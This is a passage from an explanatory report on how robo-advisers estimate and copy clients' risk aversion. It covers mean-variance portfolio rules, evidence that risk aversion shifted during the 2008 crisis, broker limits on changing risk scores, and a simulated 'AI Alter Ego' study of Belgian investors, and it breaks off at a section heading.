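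Nearly everyone should have held only the two share funds, but on average people held too little in them. The average loss was smaller among a randomly selected group who first used an interactive tool that explained the funds' histories. This was true in all 500 simulations that allowed for error in the measured attitudes, and the difference was statistically significant in 392. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because a few people had estimated losses of over 300 rand on a stake of 65.

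The tool helped most with people who acted as if the probabilities differed from those they had been given. Harrison and Ross think it is easier to call this a mistake than to call a dislike of losses a mistake. Thoma disagrees, because a person who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may simply be cautious. The method also assumes that people have the same attitude to risk with lotteries as with funds. Harrison and Ross acknowledge this, but reply that anyone who wants to allow for mistakes has to make some such assumption.

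In practice, the disagreement matters less for an adviser than for a government, because a client has asked for advice and can refuse it. Beshears and colleagues compare good advice to a doctor's, and say governments should advise only when several kinds of evidence about people's interests agree, and otherwise leave people alone. A robo-adviser could similarly use the measured γ unless the client's choices, stated plans and understanding of the product clearly support a different value.

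### Facts that γ does not contain

Looking beyond γ is much easier to justify by a client's circumstances, because nobody has to call the client irrational. Suppose Ana and Ben each have $40,000 and a γ of 4. The portfolio rule gives each a portfolio with 49% in shares, an expected return of 5.4% and a volatility of 7.8%. Ben won't need the money for 20 years, but Ana has to repay a $40,000 business loan in a year and will lose her workshop if she can't.

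In a safe account at 3%, Ana's money grows to $41,200 and she repays the loan. With 49% in shares, she can expect about $980 more, but if returns follow a bell curve, she has a 24% chance of ending the year with less than $40,000. In a year two standard deviations below the average, she would have about $35,900. After a loss, Ben can wait for a recovery or save more from his salary.

Ana's problem is that she has little capacity for loss, not that she dislikes risk more than the adviser thought. No lottery or questionnaire about her feelings would reveal this. Suppose that losing the workshop would cost her some fixed amount. Once that amount exceeds about $4,000, a 24% chance of losing it outweighs an expected $980, and even a person with no aversion to risk would choose the safe account.

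An adviser could set aside the money Ana needs and apply the rule to the rest. If she had $100,000, she would keep $38,800 in the safe account for the loan and put 49% of the other $61,200 in shares, which is 30% of her total. Another adviser given only this portfolio would infer a γ of 6.5.

Some models include a client's circumstances in γ. Capponi and colleagues, for example, let a client's risk aversion change with age and with shocks such as a change in disposable income. This can produce a sensible portfolio, but γ alone doesn't show why that portfolio suits the client. An adviser that has recorded Ana only as cautious has no basis for recommending more risk once she has repaid the loan.

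In other circumstances, no value of γ gives the right answer. A client who pays off credit card debt at 20% earns a guaranteed 20%, which is better than shares with an expected return of 8% for anyone who doesn't enjoy risk. A client without emergency savings may have to sell shares at a bad time or borrow on a credit card at 20% when the boiler breaks.

Job risk can matter even more. Suppose two clients each have a γ of 4, $100,000 in savings and future earnings worth $100,000 today. If one has a perfectly secure salary, those earnings resemble a safe account. This client should have 49% of the $200,000 total in shares, or $98,000, which takes up 98% of the savings. If the other works in finance and has earnings that rise and fall exactly with the stock market, the job already provides $100,000 of exposure to shares, so none of the savings should go into them. Real jobs fall between these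 extremes, but the German robo-advisers that Scherer and Lehner studied largely ignored the difference.

The effect of the investment horizon is more complicated than many questionnaires imply. If returns in different years are independent, the expected premium and the variance both grow roughly in proportion to time, so the fraction μ / (γσ²) stays about the same. A long horizon matters mainly because it gives the client time to earn, save or change plans after a loss, flexibility that Ben has and Ana lacks.

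None of this requires an adviser to overrule what a client wants. Ana decides how much the workshop matters. If she understands the odds and would accept losing the workshop, the adviser again has reason to defer to her, but the adviser has to ask about the loan first.

### What mean-variance preferences leave out

The formula for γ has its own defects, because variance counts a surprising gain as heavily as a surprising loss. Compare two investments:

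| Investment | 90% chance | 10% chance | Expected return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8% | −22% | 5% | 9% |
| B | +2% | +32% | 5% | 9% |

A can lose more than a fifth of the client's investment, while B can't lose any of it. Yet a client with mean-variance preferences is indifferent between them, whatever the value of γ. With γ = 4, the client values each as much as a guaranteed return of 3.4%.

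The formula can even recommend an investment that is worse in every case, which serves nobody's interests and which hardly anyone would choose. With γ = 10, B is worth 5% − 5 × 0.81%, or 0.95%, so the formula ranks a guaranteed 1% above B, even though B never returns less than 2%.

These examples are deliberately lopsided. If returns follow a bell curve, the average and the variance describe them completely, and the returns of broad index funds are often close enough to one for the formula to work well. The formula works less well for investments with a small chance of a very large loss, and for clients who care about losses as such.

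The formula also leaves out the client's goals, so an extra dollar of expected return counts the same whether the client is just short of the money needed to repay a loan or already has plenty.

### The circularity problem

To judge whether an adviser has helped a client, an evaluator needs a measure of the client's welfare, and the obvious choice is the certainty equivalent. This measure is problematic when the evaluator calculates it using the adviser's own estimate of γ.

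The cost formula then counts any departure from the recommended holding as a loss, even if the adviser picked the estimate at random.

Suppose a client's true risk aversion (γ) is 4, but the adviser estimates it at 8 and recommends holding 24% in shares. The client ignores the advice and holds 49%. Scored with the adviser's estimate, the client appears to lose 0.61% a year compared with following the advice, but actually gains 0.31%. This problem arises in Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment.

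Judging people purely by their choices has a similar problem. In Harrison and Ross's example, if buying insurance proves that the buyer is better off with it, no purchase can be a mistake. Their own method avoids this by measuring people's risk attitudes with lotteries, then using those attitudes to judge their choice of funds. But if an adviser used the same lotteries to choose the funds, its choices would again score perfectly by definition.

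Some comparisons avoid this problem because their result is the same for every γ. If two funds track the same index and one charges less, the cheaper one is better for both cautious and adventurous clients. Whether higher returns make a client better off, however, can depend on γ. The French savers whom Bianchi and Brière studied earned more after joining a robo-adviser, partly because they raised their holdings of shares by 8.6 percentage points from an average of 15.7%. Whether that part of the gain served their interests depends on how much risk they wanted and how much they could afford to lose.

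To judge whether the amount of risk serves the client's interests, the evaluator needs evidence that the adviser didn't use. One source is the choices clients make after they have had a chance to think. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, surveyed 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their answers contradicted standard rules of consistent choice, and let them reconsider. On average, the new answers followed almost all the rules better. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which such rules they wanted to follow, with money at stake. The participants then chose between lotteries, and many who broke a rule they had endorsed changed their choice to fit it.

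Revised choices are probably better evidence than first reactions, but they aren't conclusive. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that some people break the rules on purpose and regard this as rational. It also points out that such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching", so participants may be learning what the experimenter wants to hear. A person can also be perfectly consistent while misunderstanding how risky shares are.

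Regret is another possible source of evidence about a client's interests. Harrison and Ross mention that few former smokers regret quitting, while most smokers regret their lapses, which is good evidence that quitting was in their interest. But regret about investments depends heavily on luck. A client may regret a sensible portfolio after a bad year, or be delighted with a reckless one after a good year. It would be better to ask clients whether they would make the same decision again knowing only what they knew then, and to compare answers from clients who joined at different times.

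Finally, an evaluator can check whether clients met their goals, such as whether Ana repaid her loan or whether a retired client could pay the bills without borrowing. This check doesn't require an estimate of γ. But counting only successes would reward gambling. Suppose a client has $100,000 and needs $104,000 in a year. A safe account at 3% is certain to miss the goal. Putting 49% in shares gives a 57% chance of reaching it. Putting 98% in shares raises the chance to only 60% and doubles the volatility. The evaluator should therefore also record how far short clients fell when they missed their goals.

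## Whether to follow a client whose risk aversion changes

The examples so far have treated a client's risk aversion, γ, as fixed. But clients may become more cautious when they get older, lose a job or see share prices fall. An adviser that copies γ has to decide which of these changes to follow. Capponi and colleagues built a mathematical model of that decision.

### A model of a changing client

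In the model, the economy is either growing or contracting, and the adviser can see which. Each month, a growing economy has a 5% chance of starting to contract, and a contracting one has a 10% chance of returning to growth. Growth therefore lasts 20 months on average and contractions last 10. Shares offer a much better reward for risk during contractions, an assumption that Capponi and colleagues base on historical averages:

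| Phase | Safe rate | Expected return on shares | Premium | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 15.5% | 0.43 |
| Contraction | 0% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 17.3% | 0.79 |

The client's true risk aversion in month n is the product of three factors:

γ(n) = a(n) × b(n) × c(n)

The first factor, a(n), rises slowly with age. The second, b(n), reflects personal circumstances. It stays the same in most months, but occasionally a shock multiplies it by a random amount that averages 1. The third, c(n), depends on the phase of the economy and is normally higher in a contraction.

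When the adviser contacts the client, in month t, the client reports a distorted value:

g(t) = γ(t) × e^(−β × s)

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718, and s is the average monthly amount by which share returns have beaten expectations since the previous contact. If returns have fallen short, s is negative and the client reports too much caution. β measures how strong this effect is. Capponi and colleagues count it as a bias because, once the phase of the economy is known, past returns in their model do not help predict future ones.

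With β = 4, a client whose true γ is 4 will report about 5 after one month in which shares returned 5.8 percentage points less than expected. With the premium of 5% and volatility of 16% used earlier, an adviser that used the reported value would cut the client's allocation to shares from 49% to 39%.

Between contacts, the adviser updates its estimate for what it can observe:

γ̂(n) = g(t) × a(n)/a(t) × c(n)/c(t)

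It knows that the client is older and whether the economy has changed phase, but it cannot see personal shocks until the next contact. Each month it chooses the holding of shares with the aim of maximising

J(n) = E[R(n)] − (γ̂(n)/2) × Var[R(n)]

where R(n) is the portfolio's return from month n to the end of the plan, E its expected value and Var its variance. This is the mean-variance formula applied to the whole remaining period, with a γ that keeps changing.

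The longer horizon creates a difficulty. A plan that maximises J this month may not maximise it next month, even if γ̂ stays the same. Capponi and colleagues therefore treat each month's decision as the move of a separate player, who knows how the later players will respond, and they work backwards from the last month. The resulting fraction in shares is

w(n) = (1/γ̂(n)) × E[zG]/Var[zG] − (1 + r) × Cov[zG, G]/Var[zG]

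where z is next month's return on shares above the safe rate r, and G is what a dollar invested from next month will be worth at the end of the plan. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. In the last month G is 1, so the second term disappears and the first becomes the familiar portfolio rule.

The second term matters if the client becomes bolder after good months and more cautious after bad ones. A bad month then loses the client money and also lowers later expected returns, because the client goes on to hold fewer shares. This makes the final outcome more variable, so an adviser that expects this pattern should hold fewer shares from the start.

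### How often to ask

An adviser that rarely contacts the client misses personal shocks, so its information becomes outdated. But frequent contact brings in more bias, because a single month's return can be far from its expected value. Over a longer period, good and bad months partly cancel out, so the average return tends to be closer to its expected value.

To find the best compromise, Capponi and colleagues measure the average percentage error in the client's risk tolerance, 1/γ. The fraction in shares is roughly proportional to 1/γ, so a 12% error means holding about 12% too much or too little in shares. If the adviser makes contact every k months, the error is approximately

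√(2/π) × [(βσ/√k) × (1 − q) + √(β²σ²/k + v²) × q]

where σ is the monthly volatility of shares, v is the typical size of a personal shock, and q is the average number of shocks since the last contact. With a chance p of a shock each month, q = p(k − 1)/2. Longer gaps reduce the bias, βσ/√k, but increase q.

Capponi and colleagues' examples use a yearly volatility of 20% (5.8% a month), a 5% monthly chance of a shock, and shocks of size v = 0.64, so a typical upward shock raises γ by about half. The table uses these values and β = 4. Its last column applies the earlier cost formula to the same client, using the simple portfolio rule.

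| Months between contacts | Average error in risk tolerance | Part of the gain from investing lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | 14% | 4% |
| 4 | 12% | 5% |
| 6 | 13% | 7% |
| 12 | 18% | 16% |

The best interval between contacts is four months by the paper's measure but closer to two by the client's own welfare, because the formula for welfare loss squares each error, which gives more weight to large shocks the adviser missed. Monthly contact is only slightly worse than the best interval on either measure. Yearly contact reduces this client's welfare much more than monthly contact does, although the average error is the same.

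The best interval between contacts is longer for clients with a stronger bias and in more volatile markets, and shorter for clients whose circumstances change often. A client with no bias should be in constant contact, and a client who never has personal shocks needs to answer only once. Capponi and colleagues chose their value of β, the strength of the bias, for illustration. They did not estimate it, though they explain how a broker could do so from the way customers' holdings change after market moves. Halving β to 2 shortens the best interval, by their measure, from four months to two or three.

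Capponi and colleagues also assume that the adviser chooses when to contact the client. Clients who choose the dates are more likely to get in touch after extreme returns, when their bias is greatest, so Capponi and colleagues expect the best interval between contacts to be longer for them.

### Whether to cut shares in a contraction

The second result concerns c(n), the factor that makes clients more cautious when the economy contracts. Suppose the adviser holds 60% in shares during growth. In a contraction it can follow the client and cut the holding by three-tenths, to 42%. It can also stay at 60%, or go against the client and raise the holding to 78%. The table gives each strategy's long-run Sharpe ratio, calculated from the paper's formula, and results from the paper's simulations of ten years of investing.

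| Shares in contractions | Sharpe ratio | Average yearly return | Total return in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.525 | 5.3% | −11.7% or lower |
| 60% | 0.555 | 6.1% | −11.8% or lower |
| 78% | 0.568 | 6.8% | −13.4% or lower |

Cutting the share holding during contractions lowers the Sharpe ratio by 0.030, while raising the holding by the same amount adds only 0.013. The gains shrink as the holding rises, and the ratio peaks at only 0.571, when the client holds about 96% in shares during contractions. An adviser that keeps 60% in shares throughout therefore gives up very little.

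Capponi and colleagues therefore favour encouraging clients to keep a fixed mix of assets throughout the business cycle. This also means the adviser doesn't have to identify a contraction as it happens, which is much harder in practice than in the model.

But the Sharpe ratio does not measure the client's utility, because it does not depend on γ, and the right value of γ is what is in dispute. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the first half of the paper, where c(n) is part of the client's true risk aversion and an adviser that didn't follow it would be making an error.

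Under the portfolio rule, a fixed mix is right in both growth and contraction only if the client becomes more risk averse in the contraction. Holding 60% in shares is right for a client with a γ of 4.6 during growth, and for one with a γ of 7.6 during a contraction, when the premium is about twice as high. An adviser that never changes the mix therefore already allows for a two-thirds rise in risk aversion. A client whose γ stayed at 4.6 should move entirely into shares during a contraction.

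The next table gives the yearly cost of holding 42% or 60% during a contraction for clients whose true γ has risen by different amounts. All had a γ of 4.6 during growth.

| True γ in the contraction | Best fraction in shares | Cost of holding 42% | Cost of holding 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (unchanged) | 100% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 7.6 | 60% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 10.9 | 42% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 23% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

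Resisting the change harms the client in the last row. The best portfolio is worth only 1.6% a year more than the safe account, so a client left with 60% in shares would be better off with none. This client could easily be someone whose employer is about to close and who may soon have to live on their savings.

These figures also depend on the premium doubling in contractions. If it stayed at 6.6%, even a client whose risk aversion had not changed should cut shares from 60% to 48%, because shares are more volatile then. The model leaves out the market falls that often accompany the start of a recession. Capponi and colleagues argue that including them would strengthen their case, because a client who reacted to the recession by cutting shares would be selling after prices had dropped.

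### How far risk aversion moves in a crisis

The best evidence that steady weights may not allow for enough caution comes from the 2008 financial crisis. In *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017) compared the answers that 666 clients of a large Italian bank gave in mid-2007 with those the same clients gave in June 2009. One question asked them to imagine a room where they could open one of two doors, one hiding €10,000 and the other nothing, or leave by a service door with a guaranteed sum.

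In 2007, the typical client would accept about €4,000 instead of a gamble with an average payout of €5,000. By 2009, the typical client would accept about €2,500. The proportion of clients who wanted low returns and no risk rose from 16% to 43%. Clients whose risk aversion increased were four times as likely as the others to sell their shares at the worst point of the crisis.

In the mean-variance formula, the discount for a given gamble is proportional to γ if the client's wealth stays the same. Taken literally, the answers therefore imply that γ rose by a factor of 2.5. In the example above, the client's γ would rise from 4.6 to 11.4, and the best holding in a contraction would be 40%. This is almost exactly the cut that Capponi and colleagues advise against.

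The usual reply is that part of the change is bias, and Guiso and colleagues found some support for this. Risk aversion rose substantially even among clients who had lost nothing. It rose just as much among retired people with public pensions and public employees, who had little reason to fear for their income. Changes in circumstances cannot easily explain these results, although clients with exceptionally large losses showed a bigger increase on the gamble question.

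Guiso and colleagues suspected that fear was the cause and tested the idea on students, some of whom watched five minutes of a gruesome horror film before answering the same kind of question. Those who saw it demanded a 27% larger discount, and the effect came entirely from students who disliked horror films. The film had not changed their wealth or prospects. The experiment shows that fear can change the answers on which an adviser relies, though it does not prove that fear drove the bank's clients.

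If a little under half of the measured increase was real, the client's true γ would have risen from 4.6 to about 7.6, and keeping the weights steady would be right. If nearly all of it was real, the adviser should have followed the client down to about 40%. The study doesn't show which is true, because it had no later interviews to check whether the extra caution lasted. Whether fear is a mistake is also debatable, since a frightened client does suffer more from each further loss.

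Other evidence makes the size of the change uncertain. The Italian question about returns and risk was modelled on an American survey question, yet the average answer among the US households in Bakshi and colleagues' study hardly changed over the same two years. The Italian sample included only people with at least €10,000 at the bank, and fewer than half of those approached agreed to a second interview. Those who agreed closely resembled those who did not in their earlier answers and their investments, so the refusals probably do not explain the difference.

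The gamble question was also a noisy measure. About a third of clients appeared to enjoy risk in 2007, and the correlation between the two measures of risk aversion was only 0.12. Averaging over hundreds of people removes much of this noise, but an adviser can't do that when assessing a single client.

Guiso and colleagues also discuss two studies with different results. Weber and colleagues surveyed customers of an online broker in England from September 2008 and found that they took less risk as the crisis deepened, although their stated attitudes to risk did not change. Guiso and colleagues suggest that the crisis had already affected those attitudes before the first survey. Cohn and colleagues asked financial professionals to imagine a stock market crash and found that they became more fearful and risk-averse without losing any money.

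### Limits on changing a risk score

In support of infrequent contact, Capponi and colleagues cite a Wealthfront rule described in a blog post by the company's co-founder Andy Rachleff, *The Right and Wrong Reasons to Change Your Risk Tolerance* (2014). According to the post, the software let clients change their risk score once a month, and the company encouraged anyone who attempted more than three changes in a year to try another investment manager. Few clients changed their scores in response to the market, but when they did, increases were more common in months when the S&P 500 index of large US companies did well, and decreases in months when it did badly.

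It is unclear whether the limit still applies. Wealthfront kept the rule when it updated the post in December 2024. But on its help page, *How do I change my risk level for my Automated Investing Account?*, the company tells clients to press a plus or minus button and confirm, and mentions no limit. In a 2026 explanation of its risk scores, Wealthfront discourages frequent changes but sets no maximum.

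Taxes can also delay a change in a client's portfolio. According to Wealthfront's *What happens when you change the allocation or risk score*, the software moves taxable accounts to the new mix gradually to limit taxes, and an account with large untaxed gains may differ from its target for a long time. This delays a change made in panic, but also one made because the client has just lost a job.

Revolut lets clients choose a lower risk level than the one it recommends, but not a higher one (*Change my portfolio and risk level in Robo-Advisor account*). This guards against taking too much risk, which is the costlier error, but doesn't stop a client from selling after a fall. The investment app Stash relies on advice, telling clients to update their risk level only when their finances have changed, and not because of fear or optimism about the market (*Changing Your Risk Level*).

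A rule based on the reason for a change is better in principle than one based on the calendar, because it lets a client who has lost their job act at once. Wealthfront similarly accepts a large change in income, expenses or liquid wealth as a good reason for a new score, but not market performance. In a crash, however, the good and bad reasons overlap. A client who keeps most of their savings in shares can lose a third of their liquid wealth, and may then be less able to afford another loss.

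An adviser that resists too firmly may also lose the client. Capponi and colleagues cite research showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. A robo-adviser that kept buying shares in a recession could look badly mistaken for months. Suppose a client with a true γ of 7.6 becomes frightened and asks to cut their shares from 60% to 42%. Agreeing costs the client 0.4% a year while the contraction lasts. If the adviser refuses and the client closes the account and sells everything, the cost is 4.1%.

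## A simulated robot beside 20,622 real investors

The clients in the model by Capponi and colleagues were imaginary. *Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos* (D'Hondt, De Winne and colleagues, 2019) used the records of a large Belgian online broker to study what automated advice might have done for real investors. It paired each investor with an "AI Alter Ego", a simulated robo-adviser that managed an imaginary copy of the investor's account. The investors received no advice from it and never knew about it.

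The records run from January 2003 to March 2012, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis. The figures here come from the July 2019 working paper, which the researchers revised before a journal published it in 2020.

### The investors

D'Hondt and colleagues began with 22,972 investors, who had made about 1.65 million trades in 683 shares and 393 exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares and usually track an index). They dropped accounts with too few months of returns, too few assets or implausible returns, which left 20,622 investors. They also left out the investors' bonds, options and ordinary mutual funds.

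Nine in ten of the investors were men, and almost three-quarters had a university degree. Their accounts were small and poorly diversified. The median investor held shares in three companies, worth about €7,500.

The broker had asked investors about their attitudes to risk in a questionnaire required by European law. About 7% said they wanted no risk, and the researchers classed them as highly risk averse. Another 28% said they would buy more after a 20% fall, so the researchers classed them as having low risk aversion. The remaining 65% were in between.

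These answers were only weakly related to the risk of the shares people held. The median volatility of monthly share returns was 7.9% among investors who wanted no risk and 8.3% among those who would buy after a fall. Perhaps the answers were unreliable, as Bakshi and colleagues found with American households. But a cautious person could also keep most of their money in a savings account and gamble with €6,000 at an online broker, and the records would not show the savings.

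### How the robot chose a portfolio

At the end of each quarter, the robot listed every share and fund that its investor had held in the previous two years, including any since sold. It chose how much of each to hold and then left the portfolio alone until the next quarter. It could also hold cash, but it could not sell short (bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares) or invest more than the account was worth.

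The researchers restricted the list so that investors would recognise everything the robot held. They then compared three ways of choosing the amounts.

The equal-weight robot split the money evenly among all the assets on the list. The historical robot used the mean-variance formula, taking expected returns and risks from the past two years of daily prices. The machine-learning robot used the same formula but replaced the historical average returns with forecasts. For several assets, the formula is

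maximise w′μ − (γ/2) × w′Σw, with no weight below zero

where w is the list of fractions to hold, μ the list of expected returns, and Σ a table of the assets' variances and covariances. The first term is the portfolio's expected return, and w′Σw is its variance.

To make the forecasts, the researchers trained several models for each asset on ten years of monthly data, including linear regressions, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a small neural network. The inputs were the asset's own past returns, broad market factors and economic indicators such as inflation and the extra yield on risky corporate bonds. The robot used whichever model had the smallest error on data held back from training.

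Neural networks were most often the most accurate, but the elastic net, a regression that shrinks the influence of unhelpful inputs, was almost as accurate. Neither predicted individual shares well. The neural networks' typical error was about ten percentage points a month, close to the shares' average monthly volatility of 11%.

### One risk aversion for everybody

D'Hondt and colleagues set γ to one for every investor, so the robot copied each investor's familiar assets but not their caution. Two people with the same list of assets received the same portfolio, even if one wanted no risk and the other would buy more after a fall. A γ of one is also so low that, with the market figures used earlier, it puts all of a client's money in shares.

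The researchers chose a γ of one because "it maximizes the Sharpe ratio", but this is not true in general. If the robot could borrow freely, every γ would give the same Sharpe ratio. If it can't borrow, a γ of one can lower the ratio.

Suppose an investor has held two shares whose returns are unrelated. Share A has a premium of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and share B has a premium of 16% and a volatility of 40%. The mix with the highest Sharpe ratio has twice as much in A as in B. With γ = 1, the formula puts 200% of the account in A and 100% in B. The robot can invest at most 100% in total, so it shifts the mix towards B, whose extra return matters more to a client with such a low γ than its extra risk.

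| γ used by the robot | Share A | Share B | Cash | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Value above cash to a client with γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0 | 25.3% | 0.51 | −6.4% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0 | 18.9% | 0.57 | 0 |
| 6 | 33% | 17% | 50% | 9.4% | 0.57 | 2.7% |

When the forecasts are so low, relative to the risks, that the robot would keep some cash even with a γ of one, every γ of one or more gives the highest possible Sharpe ratio. On the robot's own forecasts, using a higher γ for cautious investors could never have lowered the ratio and would sometimes have raised it.

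The last column shows that the client with γ = 6 would rather hold cash than the portfolio for γ = 1, and would give up 6.4% a year to avoid that portfolio.

### The return spread

The study's main measure is the *return spread*, the robot's return minus the investor's return over the same period. If the robot earns 7% in a year and the investor earns 4%, the spread is three percentage points. The table gives the spread in percentage points a year for shares and funds together. Half of the investors had a spread between the two quartiles.

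| Robot | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −13.68 | −0.54 | 11.98 |
| Historical estimates | −12.72 | 0.58 | 13.16 |
| Machine-learning forecasts | −10.19 | 3.37 | 17.20 |

The simple robots were no use to the typical investor. The machine-learning robot was better, but its median lead of 3.37 points is small beside the differences between investors. A quarter of them beat it by more than 10 points a year, and it beat another quarter by more than 17. (The average spread was −36.6 points, apparently because of a few accounts with extreme returns, so the median is the better guide.)

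The robot's lead also depended on how often it traded. When D'Hondt and colleagues had the machine-learning robot rebalance monthly instead of quarterly, the median spread dropped to 0.64 points, before trading costs. Its forecasting models were trained on monthly data, so the drop is odd and suggests that luck contributed to the quarterly result.

According to an appendix to the paper, 60% of investors earned less than their machine-learning robot. That figure is hard to trust because the same appendix gives 56% for the equal-weight robot, which cannot be right if that robot's median spread was negative.

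Most of the robots took less risk than their investors. The median machine-learning robot had a volatility of about 17% a year, compared with roughly 28% for the median investor's shares. More return with less risk is better for every γ, so the lower risk and the spread together are stronger evidence for the robot than the spread alone. But the paper plots returns and risks separately and does not count the investors who would have had both a higher return and less risk. The spread is also flawed because the broker's records omit the investors' cash and the robot's lead came from the 2008 crisis.

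### Who gained most

D’Hondt and colleagues also compared investors by risk aversion, income and education, using the machine-learning robot with quarterly trading:

| Group | Investors | Median spread | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk aversion | 1,423 | 5.14 | 3.63 to 6.36 |
| Low risk aversion | 5,858 | 3.29 | 2.39 to 4.38 |
| Low income (under €20,000) | 2,849 | 4.13 | 3.01 to 5.20 |
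| High income (over €150,000) | 696 | 2.76 | 0.82 to 4.91 |
| Low education (no diploma) | 1,374 | 2.83 | 1.18 to 4.22 |
| High education (university) | 15,149 | 3.46 | 3.01 to 3.85 |

Only the difference in risk aversion was statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 3.11 points. The interval for income runs from 3.10 points in favour of low earners to 0.60 points in favour of high earners. Less educated investors gained less, but the interval for education also includes zero.

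These intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing random samples of investors, as if each investor's result were independent. But all the investors lived through the same decade, and all the robots used the same forecasts. The intervals show how much the median might change with different investors, but not in another decade. Even with these intervals, the difference in risk aversion is no longer quite statistically significant when the robot trades monthly.

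Every robot had the same γ, so better-suited advice cannot explain why cautious investors gained more. The difference must come from the assets they had chosen and how they had traded them, and perhaps also from the timing of the questionnaire. The law behind the questionnaire took effect in November 2007, almost five years into the data, and Guiso and colleagues found that people became much more risk averse during the crisis. Some investors may have called themselves cautious because they had just lost a lot of money. That would link caution to a large spread even if caution had no effect on how they invested.

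The researchers tested whether the spreads could be explained by the *disposition effect*, the habit of selling winners too soon and keeping losers too long. Investors with more of this habit had slightly larger spreads, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how often people traded. In a regression with further controls, high risk aversion did not predict a larger spread at the median, and people earning over €150,000 gained about four points more than those earning under €20,000. That contradicts the simple comparison. However, the regression is weak evidence either way, because its baseline is positive even for the lowest 5% of spreads, although a quarter of investors in the study beat their robots by ten points.

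A larger spread also doesn't necessarily mean a better portfolio for a cautious person. Suppose an investor with γ = 8 had all their savings in the account. By the mean-variance formula, a volatility of 28% is as bad for this investor as losing 31 percentage points of return a year, and a volatility of 17% is as bad as losing about 12. The robot would therefore be a great improvement on the investor's own holdings. But the median machine-learning robot returned only 2.6% a year, so a savings account, which is roughly what someone who wants no risk asks for, would have been far better for this investor.

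### Against an index fund

D'Hondt and colleagues also compared the investors and a version of the machine-learning robot with two index funds, one tracking the American S&P 500 and the other tracking Belgian shares. This version of the robot used a different estimate of risk and had a median spread of 2.96 points.

| Compared with | Median investor | Median robot |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | −8.50 | −6.18 |
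| Belgian fund | 1.37 | 3.93 |

The robot beat the Belgian fund but trailed the American one by 6.18 points a year. Neither fund is an ideal benchmark, because about a quarter of the shares in the study were American and 14% were Belgian. An investor in 2003 also could not have known which index would do better.

Still, a commercial robo-adviser normally makes the choice between an index fund and a handful of familiar shares for its clients. The simulated robots were not allowed to make that choice, because each could use only the kinds of investments its investor had traded. Only about a fifth of the original investors had ever traded an exchange-traded fund, so most robots had none to choose from. The most heavily traded fund did not help either, because it was designed to move each day by twice as much as the French CAC 40 index, in the opposite direction.

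### The published version

When D'Hondt, De Winne and colleagues (2020) published the study in the *Journal of Empirical Finance*, they changed the subtitle from "Who benefits from robo-investing?" to "Who might benefit from robo-investing?" They also changed the groups the abstract named as likely to gain, from people with low incomes or high risk aversion in the working paper to people with low incomes or little education in the journal.

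The change doesn't follow from the working paper's results, in which less educated investors gained less than educated ones. But every group had a significantly positive median spread, so the researchers could truthfully say that any group stood to gain. Ghysels (2019), one of the four authors, had already mentioned low education alongside low income and high risk aversion in a summary written in June 2019.

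A list of the article's highlights from UCLouvain, the university of two of the authors, suggests a reason. It includes the finding that "risk aversion bespoke" robots outperformed generic ones. Unlike the working paper, the published study therefore included robots fitted to the investor's risk aversion. Once risk aversion helped determine the robot's portfolio, it probably made less sense to treat it as just another characteristic of the people who gained.

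The highlight is encouraging for preference-copying advisers, but it does not define "outperform". If it means a higher Sharpe ratio, raising γ above one could produce that result even if the robot's γ did not match the client's. If it means a higher return, fitted robots may have done well because they held more cash in a decade with a severe crash. A test of whether copying itself helped would compare portfolios built with each investor's own γ to portfolios built with someone else's, and score them by certainty equivalent.

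### Later simulations

Two of the researchers who had used inverse optimisation to estimate investors' risk preferences, both at Vanguard, built a robot that does infer the client's preference. *Robo-Advising: Enhancing Investment with Inverse Optimization and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Yu, 2021) describes software that works out an investor's risk aversion and expected returns from past allocations, then plans several periods ahead using trial-and-error learning. On market data from April 2016 to February 2021, it consistently outperformed the S&P 500. This does not establish that the portfolio suited the investor or was better than what the investor already held.

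Researchers at Stanford ran a similar simulation alongside professional investors. Their software used public information to readjust the portfolios of US mutual funds every three months from 1990 to 2020. According to Stanford GSB, the university's business school, the human managers had beaten their benchmarks by $2.8 million a quarter. Fortune (2025) reported that the software earned $17.1 million a quarter more than the managers, and that 93% of the modified portfolios beat the managers over the funds' lifetimes. Better forecasts can evidently add a lot even to a professional's portfolio, at least in a simulation of past markets. This is not evidence for or against copying a client's risk preferences, because a mutual fund has no single client whose caution the software could match.

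The Belgian robot did not try to behave like its investor, although the name "alter ego" suggests that it did. *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could. Eighty people traded with virtual money at real market prices, and seven models used each person's recent trades, holdings and research to predict that person's trades for the next day. The best model predicted whether a person would trade with 79.2% accuracy. A simple rule, predicting that recent activity would continue, was 79.8% accurate, and always predicting no trade would have been 75.2% accurate.

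The models were less accurate at predicting what people would trade. On days when a person bought something, the best model's five guesses included at least one of the purchases only 41% of the time. Small errors like these can add up to a very different portfolio. He and colleagues describe two participants whose trading days a model predicted about equally well. For one, the simulated portfolio ended within two percentage points of the real one. The other participant gained 11.0%, while the simulated copy lost 8.4%.

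## How to measure the return spread against the client's own holdings

The return spread is the robot's return minus the return on the client's own holdings. Before calculating it, an evaluator has to decide how to treat deposits, cash, risk, costs and tax, how to combine many clients into one figure, and what to compare the robot with. Each decision can change the spread by several percentage points or reverse its sign, sometimes even when the robot and the client hold the same investments.

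### Deposits and withdrawals

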